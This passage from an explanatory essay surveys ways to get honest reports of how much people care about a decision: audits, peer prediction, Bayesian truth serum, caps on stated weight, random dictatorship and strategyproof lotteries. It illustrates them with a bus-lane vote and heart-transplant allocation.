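Random audits can deter lying even if the organiser checks only a few reports. If a false report would gain someone 2 euros and the organiser audits one report in ten, a penalty of more than 20 euros makes lying unprofitable on average, provided the audit always detects the lie. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits of heart patients' devices, with a penalty if a hospital can't justify using one. They warn that badly designed audits could do harm. For instance, a doctor who fears a penalty might withhold a heart pump from a patient who needs it.

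The council can't check how much Ana cares about a bus lane, but it could ask how often she takes the bus and compare her answer with her travel card records. This would make lying riskier, though two people who ride equally often may still value the lane very differently.

When there is no outside fact to check, an organiser can score people's answers against other people's. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, people earn more when their answer helps to predict what someone else says. If two guests stay in the same noisy hotel, an honest complaint from one helps to predict a complaint from the other, so honesty can be the best strategy.

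The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also asks people to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of residents call the lane "very important" but the average prediction was 20%. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41 points. "Not very important", which 70% chose and 80% predicted, scores the natural logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

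This can encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own feelings as a clue to other people's. Someone who cares a lot about the lane will expect others to care more than the average resident predicts, and so will expect "very important" to score best. The proof requires a large group of people who would interpret the same evidence in the same way.

Importance ratings often don't meet the conditions for either method. If Ana cares because she has a disabled son, you may learn almost nothing from her answer about how much Cal cares, so comparing their answers can't reveal a lie. The guarantees also assume that people want only a high score, but a resident with a lot at stake may accept a lower one to win the decision. And if hundreds of bus users agree to exaggerate, their answers will match, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the exaggeration.

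### Giving stated importance less influence

An organiser can limit the harm from exaggeration by capping the weight that anyone can claim. If a strong preference counts double and a weak one counts once, a side with more than two-thirds of the people wins whatever its opponents claim. On a scale from 1 to 10, a side needs more than ten-elevenths, about 91%, to be sure of winning. So an organiser can choose the cap by deciding how large a majority must be to stop a passionate minority from overruling it.

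But a cap also lowers the ratings of honest people with unusually strong feelings. If the council limits ratings to 3 in the bus lane example, Ana can't gain by exaggerating, but Ben's honest 5 also becomes a 3. The total is then 3 − 3 + 1 = +1, so the lane passes when it should fail.

A single question about strength can help if people answer honestly. In Abramowitz and colleagues' model with two options, asking whether each voter's preference is strong lowers the worst-case ratio from 3 to 1.83. This works best when a preference counts as strong if one option is at least about 2.4 times as far from the voter as the other. Knowing the exact strength of each preference would lower the ratio only to about 1.41, so the single question gives about three-quarters of the possible improvement. The improvement disappears if everyone calls their preference strong.

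Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one randomly chosen person, completely removes the incentive to lie. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) calculated how much benefit such rules can lose in the worst case. They scale each person's benefit so that it is 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite. With two options, majority vote then gives no one a reason to lie and loses no benefit, but only because the scaling treats everyone's stake as equal.

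With three options and many voters, the methods can guarantee these shares of the best possible total:

| Rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Choose an option at random | 33% |
| Random dictatorship | About 50% |
| Best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings | Between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Best strategyproof rule that consults one random voter and uses their ratings | More than 66% |

The last rule partly relies on a lottery that Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed. It picks one voter, who gives their middle option a rating x between 0 (as bad as their least favourite) and 1 (as good as their favourite). The favourite then wins with probability (4 − x²)/6, the middle option with probability (1 + 2x)/6, and the least favourite with probability (1 − x)²/6. A higher rating makes both the favourite and the least favourite less likely to win. If the middle option is worth b to the voter,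 their expected benefit is (4 − x² + b + 2bx)/6, which is highest when x equals b, so the voter does best by rating it honestly.

The guarantees become much weaker as the number of options, m, grows. Random dictatorship's guarantee falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof lottery with a guarantee of 0.37/m^(3/4), but this beats choosing an option at random only when there are more than about 50 options. They also proved that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee 94% of the best total. These results are for worst cases, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses from random dictatorship on real preferences.

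Asking people about ends instead of means, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants, makes it harder for them to tell which lie would help them. A rural surgeon can easily see which answer about distance would help their hospital, but may not know which answer about life-years would. A hospital with the right software could still work out which answer suits it, so honesty isn't always the best strategy. The approach also gives more power to the analysts who predict what each policy will achieve.

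### How the methods compare

| Method | What it guarantees | Evidence on how people behave | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (VCG) | Honesty is always a best strategy for each person acting alone | Honest reports ranged from under 10% to about half, and groups colluded when they could talk | Takes money from the group, favours people who can pay, and fails when people collude |
| Medians and moving phantoms | One person can't gain by exaggerating, if they care about the reported numbers themselves | Only about a fifth of reports were honest in experiments with median rules | Give strong feelings little extra influence, and don't protect decisions made later with the weights |
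| Costly signals | None in general, though people who care little have less reason to send one | Transplant candidates who registered at several hospitals did better and tended to be more privileged | Unfair to people short of time or money, and wasteful |
| Audits and peer scoring | Can make lying unprofitable if there is a fact to check or people's answers help to predict one another | Untested here for importance ratings that affect a decision | Importance is private, and a large stake can outweigh the penalty or score |
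| Less use of stated importance | A cap limits the harm from exaggeration, and random dictatorship removes the incentive | Random dictatorship lost a limited share of the benefit in calculations with real preferences | People with unusually strong feelings may lose when they should win |
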